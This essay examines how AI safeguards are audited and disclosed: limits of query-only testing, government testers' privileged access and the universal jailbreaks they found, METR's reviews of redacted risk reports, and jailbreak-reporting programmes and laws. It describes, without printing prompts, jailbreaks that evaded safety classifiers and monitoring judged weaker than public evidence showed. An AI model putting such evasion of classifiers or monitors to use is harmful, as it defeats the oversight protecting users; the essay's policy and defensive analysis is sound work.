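### What queries can't tell an auditor

Suppose a safeguard fails on one in 10,000 dangerous requests, and an attacker needs only one failure. An auditor who sends 1,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure. If the safeguard blocks all 1,000, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which is thirty times the true rate.

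Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to send queries. With white-box access, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, examine its internal calculations, and retrain it to see which dangerous abilities its safety training has only suppressed. The paper also argues for giving auditors documents, code, information about the training data and the company's own test results, which can show them where to look. A company could provide much of this without handing over the weights, by letting auditors work through a restricted interface or on its premises.

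### Details for selected testers

As a compromise, in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI kept many details of their safeguards from the public but shared them with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, CAISI. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute received non-public tools and safeguard details from both companies.

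According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers could try safeguards before release and compare models with no, some and full protection. Anthropic also gave them a description of the safeguards' architecture, a record of known weaknesses, its detailed content rules and the classifiers' scores. Access to the scores probably saved the testers a lot of time, as it did for attackers of image classifiers.

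They found a weakness in early classifiers that let requests avoid detection entirely, and Anthropic patched it. They also developed several universal jailbreaks. One led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because blocking that attack alone would have left the underlying weakness in place.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors and have individual protections switched off to test the others separately. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. It at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after more work it combined the flaws with an attack on the model itself and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

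These are mostly the companies' own accounts, and nobody repeated the tests without the extra access for comparison. OpenAI also points out that real attackers would not have had the same help, since it had switched off account bans for AISI, among other things. By the end of the project, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and set off many flags while developing one. An ordinary user would probably have been banned before finding one.

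The arrangement is voluntary, however, and testers can lose their access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations, but AISI had tested Mythos 5, which was limited in the same way. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier models in future.

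Two weeks later, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their next models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, attributes this to Politico, which quoted a US official calling it standard policy for new frontier models. AISI could still test them later, but it would have less chance to get a safeguard changed before the public started using the models.

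### When only the reviewer has seen the evidence

Private access also means that everyone else has to trust the reviewer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, argued that the company's models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the internal version.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have had too much confidence in the monitoring.

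A company may have good reason to withhold such examples, since they might show how to avoid the monitoring. But it can keep the details private and still tell readers that the missing evidence counts against it.

A reviewer's independence depends partly on its contract. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say the publication process did not change their conclusions. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had better terms. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted information.

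Those rights mattered in a companion assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. Readers can't check that evidence, but they at least know that METR's conclusions rely on it. In March, METR (2026) had similarly read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the public version's redactions in its review.

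### Reporting a jailbreak

Someone who discovers a software flaw usually tells the developer privately, allows time to fix it, and then publishes. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. The delay protects users, and publication lets them learn what happened and helps other developers avoid the same mistake.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say that people who find jailbreaks often have no way to report them. By their account, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers that offer any concrete way to do so. To report a jailbreak that involves chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher has to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the report by rules the researcher can't see.

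The agreements have no clear end. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. If the participant stays silent, the second company's users can remain exposed.

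Three other developers, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply.

Both writers have an interest in the subject, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and others, and Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks. But they also quote the programmes' terms, and they credit Anthropic with a better programme. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks that anyone can use without a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and may warn other companies. The channel pays nothing and covers only Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

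### Why companies want confidentiality

The best argument for confidentiality is that anyone can use a published jailbreak until the company repairs the safeguard. The argument is stronger for AI than for most software, because a repair may stop only the reported version of a jailbreak, and other companies' models may share the weakness. It justifies hiding the prompts, perhaps for a long time, but not hiding that someone found a universal jailbreak, how serious it was or how long the repair took.

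Companies also have self-interested reasons for secrecy. They like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so a successful jailbreak embarrasses them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a written report could later help someone suing the company prove negligence, so the company has a reason not to acknowledge reports at all.

Google objects that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on reporting buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a new classifier after Amazon's report, which partly supports their reply. Even if Google is right that repairs are slow, it still needs to know what to repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that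 Google's thumbs-down button let them complain about an answer but not explain the jailbreak that produced it.

Handling reports of safeguard bypasses takes staff and time. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, discusses how well methods for handling software flaws suit AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two agencies welcomed bounty programmes but warned that sorting the reports could be a significant burden. They left open how public the programmes should be.

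Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse to share this work. It would check who is submitting a jailbreak, grade it by common rules, and warn every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once. The companies would have a limited time to make repairs before the researcher could publish. The clearinghouse would also publish how often people broke each model and how quickly its developer responded.

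CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates repairs between companies, has been a similar clearinghouse for software since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into CERT/CC's process, though developers don't have to take part. A clearinghouse for AI would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need very good security.

### How long does a severity score last?

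In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had worked on with industry partners. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's initial level comes from adding four scores, any of which can become out of date.

| Score | What it measures | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools catch up |
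| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | Someone finds new uses for it |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort a working attack takes once someone knows the technique | Someone automates it |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Someone rediscovers or publishes it |

Anthropic illustrates the first kind of change with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before any other tool did would have scored high for capability gain. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

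Discoverability can change much faster, and in the opposite direction. A technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and it gets the full score once it is public. The same jailbreak can therefore look less severe while its reporter keeps it confidential than after someone posts it online.

This is reasonable for deciding what to fix today, but the score may not stay valid for long. If five other teams are looking for jailbreaks, and each has a 5% chance per month of finding this one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, in the first month and about 79% within six months. These figures are invented, but AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in only six hours. The company may not learn if someone else finds the jailbreak, since a criminal wouldn't report it.

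Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise the final level above the initial one but never lower it, so they could account for this risk from the start. A published score would be more useful with a date and a deadline for rechecking it.

### What the law lets companies leave out

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new model. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the full text for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction.

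The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the regulator more information than the public. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the EU's AI Office their full framework and model reports, except what national security laws require them to withhold. The public gets summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks. Companies can remove details from them that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

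A reader in California can thus see that something is missing, while a European regulator can usually read the missing material. Under either system, a company might try to hide a poor test result by arguing that publishing it would lead attackers to a weak safeguard. The AI Office could judge that argument against the full report, but the California reader would have only the company's explanation.

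The code also limits how long companies can silence some testers. Signatories agree to give selected independent evaluators free access to their models after release, and not to block or delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would make a serious risk worse. This is much closer to coordinated disclosure than an agreement with no end date, but it does not cover everyone who finds a jailbreak.

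### A government test with unpublished rules

Governments can also keep safeguards secret from the public. In 2026 the White House talked with OpenAI and Anthropic about a framework for evaluating frontier models' cyber risks, but decided not to publish the details. According to a commentary in Semafor, the government asked developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Critics compared keeping the framework secret to approving medicines or testing cars by secret methods.

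The commentary partly defends the decision. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government has no finished standard to hide. It also argues that early access gives the government a head start on new methods of cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private anyway.

That is a good reason to withhold what the tests find, such as a new way to break into a power company's network, but a weaker reason to withhold the rules. The government could publish which abilities it tests for and what result would delay a release, while keeping the test questions and any flaws it finds secret. If the rules are still rough, publishing them would let outside experts help improve them.

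If the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed a demanding test or an easy one, or whether the government treats competing companies alike.
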